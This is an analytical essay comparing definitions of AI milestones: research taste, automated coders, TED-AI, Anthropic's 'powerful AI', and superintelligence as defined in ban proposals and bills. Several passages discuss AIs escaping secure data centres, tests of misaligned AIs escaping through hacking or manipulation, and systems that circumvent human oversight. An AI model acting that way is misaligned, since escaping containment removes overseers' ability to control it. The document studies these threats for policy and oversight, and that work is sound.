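The revised SAR and SIAR both treat research taste as a single quantity, although it covers several activities. An AI that chooses the next experiment can learn within days whether it chose well. An AI that sets a laboratory's direction may wait years for results, so it gets much less feedback to learn from. An AI could therefore be superb at choosing experiments and poor at choosing directions, and a single score would not show the difference.

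Kokotajlo and Lifland's suggestions for training taste test quite different skills. One exercise is to predict an experiment's result before it runs. Another is to give an AI no information about the past six months and ask it to predict that period's most promising breakthroughs. An AI could plausibly excel at one and fail the other.

A single scale also assumes that there is a top researcher, but one person may be best at spotting promising ideas and another at understanding strange results. The 2025 definitions partly dealt with this by requiring an SAR to match other top researchers with complementary skills. The revised test instead imagines a staff who are all as skilled as the top researcher.

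The border between research taste and coding is unclear too. When a training run produces an odd result, working out whether it is a bug or a discovery takes both abilities. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, and METR lists this among the model's limitations. METR also warns that more complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions.

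The distinction between coding and taste is still worth keeping. OpenAI's agents wrote a great deal of code in 2026 while doing very little high-level planning, as one would expect if the two were separate abilities. Treating taste as one number is reasonable in a forecasting model, because splitting it up might require a dozen more guesses. But a company that wanted to show it had an SAR should test direction-setting, experiment selection and interpretation separately.

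### Whether anyone can check the present-day condition

All the revised tests apply to the AI as if it were dropped into the present day. Like the 2016 date in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, this keeps the standard from changing as AI changes people's jobs. The AC test compares the AI with human coders who work without AI.

Nobody can send a future model back in time, so any real test has to approximate the comparison. A company could give the same list of projects to a group of engineers without AI and to AI agents without engineers, but it would be hard to find typical engineers who are willing to work without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study that found AI sped up coding by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April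 2026 survey, Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4, though they may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

The meaning of "the present day" also changes over time. The AI Futures Project wrote its tests in December 2025 and was still forecasting AC and SAR in late 2026. By then the leading companies had more chips, so 5% of their supply could run more copies of an AI. If "the present day" means the date of each new forecast, a system could fail the test one year and pass it the next without improving. Specifying a date, a number of staff and an amount of computing power would solve this.

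Indirect measures of AC also have problems. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when AC would arrive, but Lifland and colleagues conceded in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to AC. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AC corresponds to an uplift of about 20, while the group's full model gave 32. An uplift of 20 would be strong evidence that AC was close, but uplift measures people working with AI, and AC is defined as AI that can do the work without them.

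To test for TED-AI, a tester could choose remote jobs at random, allow three months of preparation, and see whether employers could do without the people who held those jobs. Testing for ASI would be much harder because no human work would be good enough to compare it with, and judges might be unable to tell whether an answer was better than the best human's by as much as the definition requires.

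### TED-AI as a cap in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation in the form of a scenario, with TED-AI as a stopping point. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

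Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments track down almost all AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human geniuses. Rodriguez and Cox identify this level as top-expert-dominating AI in a summary for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The pause lasts until around 2040 in the scenario, though Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 if making superintelligence safe took that long.

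The plan stops at this level because its safety measures depend on keeping AIs inside secure data centres even if they want to escape. Alexander thinks this can work for systems as capable as the best humans but not for superintelligence. AIs at this level could still do most white-collar work and much of the research on making their successors trustworthy. Stopping earlier would be safer in one respect, but it would leave more of that research to people, and the plan treats the agreement as temporary.

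A cap at TED-AI needs a maximum, but the definition of TED-AI sets only a minimum, "at least as good as" top experts, which an ASI also meets. The group's definition of ASI supplies one possible limit, but it is so far above the best humans that an AI could be dangerously superhuman without reaching it.

An AI's uneven abilities make the limit harder to set. By the time it equals top experts at its weakest tasks, it may be far beyond them at its strongest. If its strongest tasks include hacking or persuading people, a secure data centre may not contain it. If the governments instead capped each skill at the level of the best human, the AI might have to remain below expert level at many other tasks and never become a TED-AI. Plan A tries to manage the most relevant dangers directly, by testing whether AIs deliberately made misaligned can escape through hacking or manipulation.

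TED-AI also has no upper limit on speed or number. In the scenario, millions to billions of AIs at this level could together accomplish far more than any group of human experts. Rodriguez and Cox describe a separate limit, a system of tradable computing permits that keeps each country's growth to one doubling a year.

Limiting computing power doesn't limit capability if algorithms improve. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project proposal, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover a much more efficient way to build AI, which could then become superhuman on modest hardware. Another participant replied that Plan A also includes substantial efforts to slow progress in algorithms. Even so, inspectors who counted only chips could miss a system that had passed the ceiling. They would have to test the AI itself, which would require a much more exact definition of TED-AI.

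## Anthropic's "powerful AI", the country of geniuses in a datacenter

Anthropic's milestone, "powerful AI", combines a standard of skill close to TED-AI's with explicit numbers for speed and copies. The definition comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. It is the starting point for his predictions, which cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about AI's dangers, so the benefits and risks he describes depend on the same level of AI.

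### The definition clause by clause

The definition has six clauses, which Amodei summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter":

| Clause | What it requires | Quality or quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Quality |
| Interfaces | Can use text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet as a remote worker does, with more skill than the most capable humans | Quality |
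| Autonomy | Does tasks that take hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary | Quality |
| Physical tools | Has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Quality |
| Copies and speed | The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Quantity |
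| Cooperation | The copies can work separately or together | Both |

Much of the remaining wording is illustration. Amodei writes that the AI could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, direct experiments or make videos. Doing one of these is weak evidence that an AI meets the definition, since many mathematicians who will never win a major prize prove new theorems. Other details are guesses about the system. It would probably resemble today's language models, might consist of several models working together, and could "in theory" design its own robots.

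There are no Nobel Prizes in programming, mathematics or engineering, so Amodei's comparison with Nobel Prize winners presumably refers to people of similar standing in those fields. The AI has to meet this standard only in "most relevant fields", so it can fall short in some, and he gives examples of relevant fields rather than a full list. He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, though he acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether a single such ability exists.

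The clause on interfaces is stricter than the clause on intelligence, but it gets less attention. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for example, explained the country of geniuses as machines with Nobel-level genius across numerous sectors. The interface clause requires the AI to do everything a person can do remotely, and to do it with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". An AI could be smarter than a typical laureate in most fields and still be less skilled than the best living scientist or negotiator. Amodei introduces the phrase with "again", so he seems to think both clauses set the same standard. Taken literally, though, the interface clause puts powerful AI at Level 5 on DeepMind's scale (superintelligence), while the intelligence clause alone would fit Level 4.

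The standard for autonomy is only a "smart employee", and it isn't clear what has to last for weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raised this problem in November 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Amodei could mean that the AI does tasks that would take a skilled person weeks, or that it works alone for weeks. The two readings differ greatly because powerful AI is so fast. An AI that works nonstop for one week at ten times human speed does 1,680 hours of work, or 42 forty-hour weeks, which is most of a working year. At 100 times human speed, it would do more than eight years of work.

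The clause on copies depends on the developer's hardware as well as on the AI, because it is about how many copies could run on the computers used for training. If a company trained the same model on a hundredth of the chips, the model would be just as capable but might no longer qualify.

The speed requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI systems were already 10 to 100 times as fast as people in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and he thought the two had roughly cancelled out. His requirement is also about how fast the AI reads and acts, which is an easier standard than finishing tasks 30 times as fast, as the superhuman coder must.

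The definition doesn't set a price or a success rate, and it doesn't require any effect on the world, although Amodei expects large ones. In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters a lot. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so separate teams could pursue them at the same time. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers, which is why he cares about the number of copies of the AI as well as their intelligence.

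But he also lists things that more intelligence can't easily speed up. Cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials can take years, and particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. A country of geniuses would face the same limits, at least at first. This is why Amodei expects powerful AI to change the world over the five to ten years after it arrives, rather than within days.

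### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

Amodei finds AGI an imprecise term that has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", and he worries that people take claims about AI less seriously when they sound like science fiction. He did use the term in a 2022 internal memo, where he put the chance that "AGI" would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

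The name "powerful AI" is no more precise than "AGI", and Arena Magazine observed that other people might call the same thing AGI or even artificial superintelligence. Amodei's list of conditions is what makes his term clearer. His other suggested name, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", would have been misleading, because the conditions include Nobel-level ability, which most experts are nowhere near, and writing extremely good novels, which is neither science nor engineering.

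### Whether the bar has moved

Amodei's formal definition hasn't changed since 2024, but he and Anthropic have also described powerful AI in ways that set a lower or higher standard.

| Version | Skill | Copies | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay definition, October 2024, repeated January 2026 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields; better than the best humans at remote tasks | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed |
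| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Thought experiment, January 2026 | Much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist | 50 million | Ten actions for each human one |
| Policy essay, June 2026 | "Geniuses" | 100 million | Not stated |

The standard in Anthropic's submission is clearly the lowest. The AI only has to match a Nobel laureate, not surpass the most capable humans, and writing is missing from the list of disciplines. The AI may seek "clarification and feedback", while the essay mentions only clarification. The submission keeps the phrase "country of geniuses", which suggests large numbers, but a single copy working at human speed could have all four properties it lists.

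Anthropic forecast a system with the same four properties for late 2026 or early 2027, citing Amodei's essay as the source. If a system with those properties appeared in early 2027 but ran in only a few copies, Anthropic could claim that the forecast had come true, but a critic who relied on the essay could reasonably disagree.

The thought experiment of January 2026, by contrast, sets a much higher standard than being smarter than a Nobel laureate. Amodei asked readers to imagine that they were a national security adviser and that a country of 50 million geniuses, all "much more capable" than any laureate, had appeared around 2027. Fortune (2026) opened its report with the answer he expected, that this might be the most serious national security threat in a century. But he meant the country as an analogy, and he had repeated his old definition a few paragraphs earlier.

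The amount of labour may not have increased. If "millions" means two to nine million, the 2024 definition, at 10 to 100 times human speed, describes the labour of 20 million to 900 million people, assuming that the work can be divided and that speed turns into finished work. Fifty million geniuses working at ten times human speed would do the work of 500 million people, which is within that range. However, Amodei is inconsistent about speed. In the same sentence that gives the ten-to-one advantage, he also puts AI at hundreds of times human speed, which would multiply the total.

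In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used "powerful AI" without defining it again and doubled the population of the country of geniuses to 100 million. To show how much power such a country would have, he assigned 10 million geniuses each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. The larger population is not a new requirement for powerful AI.

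Amodei also did not suggest using powerful AI as a legal threshold. Anthropic's legislative proposal, released with the essay, would cover models above a certain amount of computing power, which a regulator can measure. A regulator would struggle to establish that a model was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Outside experts would test the covered models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

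### Greenblatt's version

In his analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to make the forecast definite enough for events to prove it wrong. He concluded that powerful AI would be able to:

- automate AI R&D fully or almost fully, so that progress without human help would be at least about as fast as it would be with human labour;
- do all or nearly all of the remote work in scientific R&D at any one company or laboratory, for most organisations in most relevant fields, once it had enough background;
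- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take on a substantial share of that work in the United States at once, perhaps more than 25%.

Greenblatt inferred all three capabilities from the high standard of skill and the large number of fast copies in Amodei's description, without tracing each one to a particular clause. Amodei's text supports the scientific R&D capability most directly. It describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them through laboratory robots or by instructing people, as a professor instructs graduate students. Amodei says AI would perform, direct and improve nearly everything biologists do, which is more than Greenblatt claims.

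The interface clause implies that powerful AI could do white-collar jobs, and the 25% figure looks cautious. If the United States had 20 million remote white-collar jobs, a quarter would be 5 million. Two million copies working around the clock at human speed would put in as many hours as 8.4 million people on a 40-hour week, which is more than enough to cover those jobs. Greenblatt put a question mark after the figure and added that regulation might prevent AI from taking on so much work.

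The inference about AI R&D is less certain. Amodei's list includes programming, mathematics and engineering, and most AI research needs only a computer, but a research programme can last for years. If the autonomy clause covers only tasks that would take a person weeks, powerful AI might still need people to set the direction of the research. But if it means the AI can work alone for weeks at 10 to 100 times human speed, the AI could carry out projects that would take people years, which mostly resolves this concern.

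Greenblatt acknowledged how much he had to guess. He couldn't tell which reading of "weeks" Amodei intended, or whether the forecast referred to the beginning or the middle of a range of capability. He took "virtually fully" automated AI R&D to allow for rare questions about priorities, or human involvement too infrequent to delay the work. He also assumed that the AI wouldn't need to automate collecting data from the physical world.

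Greenblatt also considered a reading in which Amodei's AI could do any one job at a large company but not replace the whole company. This might be the case if research depends on colleagues who think differently and Amodei's geniuses are all alike. Greenblatt rejected this reading because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses", and he invited corrections.

Two months later, Amodei published statements that fit Greenblatt's reading fairly well. In a passage on white-collar work, he wrote that powerful AI would technically be enough for "most or all jobs". He also thought AI might be only a year or two from autonomously building its next generation, but he didn't say that every powerful AI must be able to do this.

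An AI could have all three of Greenblatt's capabilities and still not be powerful AI. It could keep AI research going at the pace of human researchers without being smarter than a Nobel laureate, and none of the three requires writing a good novel. The list is therefore better for showing that the forecast has failed than for confirming that it has come true.

Greenblatt would consider the forecast clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems "obviously don't seem capable of any of these". He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but, to be charitable, allowed the first half. Read literally, the test is also generous because the forecast is clearly false only if AI lacks all three capabilities. It would not be clearly false if AI could automate AI R&D but couldn't do most office jobs.

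Greenblatt regarded AI R&D as the minimum that Anthropic had predicted and the easiest capability to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The other two would take longer to judge, because an AI needs time to learn about each job and employers may be slow to adopt it. A company might also keep its best system secret, though he expected strong public evidence to emerge soon. People could still disagree about what counts as "obviously".

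### Two borderline systems

Suppose an AI gives Nobel-level answers in most fields, but a person has to correct it once for every week's worth of human work. Amodei's definition allows powerful AI to ask for clarification, so a system that detected its own uncertainty and asked a good question would probably qualify. A system that didn't detect its errors could still do tasks of hours or days but would fail on tasks of several weeks. Anthropic's submission is a little more lenient because it allows feedback, but the AI would still have to detect when it needed feedback.

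The corrections would also limit how many copies anyone could use. At ten times human speed, a copy running nonstop does a week of human work every four hours, so it needs 42 corrections a week. A million copies would need 42 million corrections a week. If each took an hour, this would take more than a million full-time supervisors.

This system would not automate AI R&D by Greenblatt's standard, which allows only very rare human involvement. Whether it would automate office jobs is less clear. Many employees have a manager who corrects their work every week, so the AI might replace the employees but not their managers. If it needed correcting only once per calendar week, each correction would cover 42 weeks of human work, so the system would need less supervision than almost any employee.

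Another AI might meet every other condition in Amodei's definition but need so many chips that its developer could run only a thousand copies. It would not be powerful AI under the 2024 definition, although it would have all four properties in the submission. Running around the clock at ten times human speed, the thousand copies would do as many hours of work as 42,000 people. That is 84 times the staff of a company with 500 researchers, so the copies could probably automate its research. They could also take over the remote work at most individual laboratories, but they could fill less than 1% of the 5 million office jobs. The system would have two of Greenblatt's three capabilities, so the forecast would not be clearly false by his test.

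Excluding this system makes sense for predicting effects on employment, because a thousand copies can't staff an economy, but it is harder to justify in a plan for managing risks. A thousand geniuses might be enough to design a biological weapon, and if they could automate AI research, they could work on making themselves cheaper to run. A government that waited for millions of copies might have very little time left to take precautions.

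## Superintelligence as campaigners for a ban define it

Most definitions of superintelligence go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2014 passage quoted by AISafety.info, he defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The site describes this as by far the highest standard among the milestones it explains, which include AGI and transformative AI. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence start from similar wording, but some use a quite different definition when they draft laws.

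Bostrom's wording has varied. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including science, social skills and wisdom. The comparison there is with the best humans, whereas the 2014 definition refers only to "humans". A third version, quoted by the computer scientist Wilks (2019), requires superiority in "many very general cognitive domains", and Wilks reports that Bostrom concedes it is vague. "Many" is a much weaker requirement than "virtually all". An AI could be far better than people at mathematics, engineering and military strategy, which might be enough to make it dangerous, and still be a poor judge of character.

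### Each human, or all of them together

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It asks for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The definition of superintelligence comes from an introductory paragraph, not the demand itself. According to that paragraph, AI companies want to build AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

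"All humans" could mean each human separately or everyone working together. An AI that designs medicines better than any living chemist outperforms all chemists in the first sense. It would have to outperform the whole pharmaceutical industry to do so in the second. DeepMind's Superhuman level compares AI with each human separately.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has compared such AI with both individual humans and all humans combined. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares, argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at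 almost every mental task. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon went further, describing an AI "better at every cognitive task than any human, likely every human combined".

The difference between the two comparisons shrinks if an AI runs in many copies. Bostrom has a separate term, collective superintelligence, for a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). In 1998 he excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence because they aren't intellects and are worse than one person at many things. They aren't collective superintelligences either, because AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than today's human groups. Amodei's country of geniuses might be a collective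 superintelligence, even if no single copy was superintelligent. A ban on any AI system that outperforms all humans would therefore have to specify whether a million cooperating copies count as one system.

### By how much

An AI that was 1% better than the best human at everything would fit the description in MIRI's book, but probably not the Future of Life Institute's "significantly" or Bostrom's "greatly". None of the three gives a number for the margin, but the AI Futures Project sets it at twice the gap between the median professional and the best. Bourgon thinks even "Einstein, but for everything" understates the margin, which he compares to the gap between an average person and a mouse or an ant.

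The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" has to exclude tasks at which no AI can significantly outperform humans. For example, many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly.

One way to measure a margin comes from *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to MIRI's book, which discusses scoring predictions with logarithms. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If an AI gave 80% to an event that occurred and the best human forecaster gave 40%, the AI's lead would be:

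log₂(0.8) − log₂(0.4) = 1 bit

A law could in principle require a lead of a certain number of bits, but a lead in forecasting doesn't show how much better the AI would be at negotiating or running a company.

MIRI has a reason to care less about the margin, because it expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. Its evidence includes the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human player three days later. If other abilities developed this way, a system that narrowly beat everyone would soon beat everyone by a large margin. But a computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the result of each is clear at once. Much cognitive work gives slower and less certain feedback,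 so the margin could matter for years.

### Definitions by danger

MIRI's proposed treaty defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by what it could do to people, instead of comparing it with human performance as MIRI had before. *Article II* of the draft on the book's website applies the term to any AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" means that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

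ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for a ban, also defines superintelligence by danger, but sets a lower threshold. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency, defines superintelligence as systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's later *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drops the reference to international stability. It defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

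Any AI that meets MIRI's treaty definition also meets ControlAI's, because an AI that could destroy humanity could certainly do serious damage to British security. The reverse isn't true, since an AI that could cripple Britain's intelligence services might be far from able to kill everyone.

Neither definition requires broad ability. AISafety.info uses a separate term, "uncontrollable AI", for AI that can defeat any measure people take to correct it or restrict its influence, and notes that such AI need not be AGI or superintelligent. Powerful hacking skills might be enough. ControlAI's bill would classify such a system as superintelligent even if it couldn't write a decent essay. That seems reasonable in a law meant to prevent harm, but it differs greatly from what Bostrom means by the word.

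Whether an AI meets a definition based on danger also depends on how well people can defend themselves. If Britain repaired the weaknesses in its military networks, an AI that could previously have disabled them might no longer count as an ASI, even though the AI itself hadn't changed. An AI on a computer with no outside connections may have every skill it needs to subvert a government and still be unable to do it. ControlAI's wording, "can cause serious damage", doesn't make clear whether such an AI would count.

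### An AGI that outranks a superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, puts AGI unusually high in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. His scale has four levels of general-purpose AI:

- Human-competitive AI, or "weak" AGI, performs tasks at the level of an average human and sometimes exceeds it.
- Expert-competitive AI, or "partial" AGI, performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy.
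- "Full" AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, and learns new skills efficiently.
- Superintelligence far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise, whether through generality, quality, speed or something else.

Aguirre suggests picturing full AGI as the ten most capable people you know of combined into one, who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. His bare minimum for superintelligence is many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. By this standard, an AI that narrowly beat every individual human at every task would only be an AGI, although it would fit the description of superintelligence in MIRI's book.

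Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence much lower than Aguirre does. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, requires an artificial superintelligence to have three characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
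- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control.

The bill requires a "superintelligence" to match people's cognitive skill, not exceed it, and doesn't specify which people. Aguirre's full AGI has to match top experts at nearly everything, so it is more skilled and more general than this "superintelligence" needs to be.

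A September 2026 proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sets the standard lower still. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, defines an AI as superintelligent if its capabilities match or exceed human cognitive performance in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The summary replaces "most" with "a broad range" and doesn't mention autonomy. An AI also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", whatever its other abilities. Either criterion is enough, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal require both broad ability and a potential threat to human control.

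The first part of the Sanders and Casar definition, read literally, may cover Aguirre's lowest level, weak AGI. His examples of weak AGI were OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which were on sale before anyone drafted the bill. The sponsors presumably didn't mean to call those models superintelligent, and a court might take "human cognitive performance" to mean the best human performance, though the wording doesn't require that reading.

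| Definition | Whom the AI has to beat | By how much | Ability or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Ability |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans, separately or together | "Significantly" | Ability |
| MIRI's book | Every human separately | Any margin | Ability |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Collective human expertise | Far | Ability |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Humanity, as an opponent | Enough to destroy it | Danger |
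| ControlAI's bill | The British state, as an opponent | Enough to seriously damage national security | Danger |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Humans, unspecified | Equality is enough | Both |
| Sanders and Casar | Humans, unspecified | Equality is enough | Either |

### What inspectors could check in advance

Developers can't use any of these definitions to determine beforehand whether a planned training run would be legal. They learn what a model can do mainly by testing it after they have built it. If MIRI is right about how fast AI passes human ability, a model could go from harmless to superintelligent during a single run. Nobody could safely carry out the decisive test of the treaty's definition, since it would mean letting an AI try to destroy humanity. A workable ban therefore needs a stand-in for superintelligence that inspectors can measure earlier.

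Computing power is the most common stand-in, because developers have to assemble the chips before they can train anything. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill applies to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require developers of these systems to take part in a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day, but it wouldn't ban superintelligence. The programme would advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill's definition of superintelligence matters only for that advice. The energy secretary could propose replacing the 10²⁶ threshold, but Congress would have to approve the change.

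MIRI's draft treaty would apply at a far smaller scale. It defines a covered cluster as any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running continuously at full capacity, 16 H100s would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so they would need about 200 years to reach the Senate bill's threshold. To prevent evasion, the draft counts chips in separate machines as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work on the same task. It also counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so developers couldn't avoid the rules by starting from an old model.

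Since better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power, a ban may have to cover research too. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposed restricting some AI research as well as banning large training runs. Scher works for MIRI, and that November he helped write a fuller version of its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which recommends halting dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Research is harder to inspect than chips, and Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work. The treaty's definition of the methods behind frontier models also leaves out anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, so better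 instructions could make an existing model more capable without using any method the definition covers.

Another campaign group, PauseAI (2024), wanted to halt the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Anyone can compare a new model with GPT-4 after training, but the model may be better at coding and worse at something else. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". That wording won't go out of date, but a regulator would have to decide how powerful a system must be for the pause to apply.

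Aguirre's stand-in is a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. His full AGI has all three, while AlphaFold is superhuman at one task but neither general nor autonomous. *Keep the Future Human* favours "tool AI", meaning narrow AI and human-competitive general AI with guaranteed control. Developers know in advance whether they intend to build a system that acts alone, so autonomy can be partly checked before training. However, customers can often turn a question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to other software. Both American bills try to cover this by including AI that someone could "easily" modify to have the listed capabilities.

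ControlAI's bill would require monitoring of computing power use but set no limit on it. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their capacity, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. The bill's main restrictions apply to four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An AI has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction, so a hacking tool that a person steers throughout wouldn't count. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering training data, against material improvements in these skills. Deliberately trying to produce such an improvement would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

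The bill would punish intentional work on automated AI R&D just as severely. That term covers AI that does a substantial part of AI research, including the design of specialised chips, with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage.

OpenAI's automated research intern would probably be legal under this test, because it does well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would be legal, however capable it was, if a person approved the plan before each stage, but building it would be a crime if it chose its own experiments for months without approval. One advantage of the test is that inspectors could check approval records without measuring research taste. But a manager might satisfy the wording by approving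 hundreds of plans a day without reading them, even if the system were fully able to improve itself.

### Whether the term is too vague to legislate

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition". In IBM's *AI superintelligence*, a researcher named Smolinski jokes that six computer scientists would give 12 different definitions of it. Such vagueness is a serious objection to a criminal ban, because people should be able to tell in advance what could send them to prison.

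Campaigners largely accept that superintelligence has no crisp definition. Bourgon said on Clearer Thinking that many people want one, but that he doesn't think there is a standard one. Campaigners instead draft their laws so that the outcome of a case doesn't depend on what the word means. Under MIRI's draft treaty, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A prosecutor would need to prove how many chips the developer used, but not what the resulting AI could do.

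This is a good answer for proposals that rely on computing power, but a low limit on chips also catches work that has little to do with superintelligence. MIRI accepts this drawback and would let an international agency authorise work and revise the limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes itself as an illustration by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

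The answer works less well for ControlAI's bill, which replaces one vague term with several others. The bill counts an improvement in a precursor skill as "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful. If a new model broke into 45% of test systems and its predecessor broke into 40%, two experts could easily disagree about whether that was meaningful. The government could publish thresholds, but the bill would treat them only as evidence. A developer that followed the prescribed precautions could still be convicted, because courts would also have to consider whether it took adequate additional ones. Regulations could reduce the uncertainty, and the bill would make ministers review the reasoning behind them at least every six months.

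Neither ControlAI's bill nor the Sanders and Casar proposal has good prospects. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that bills from individual members rarely become law, and described the American proposal as unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government wouldn't support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel conceded in a PoliticsHome article that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own.

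Other legislation avoids the problem by regulating risk. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) weighs a frontier model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, whether or not the model is superintelligent.

### How companies use the word

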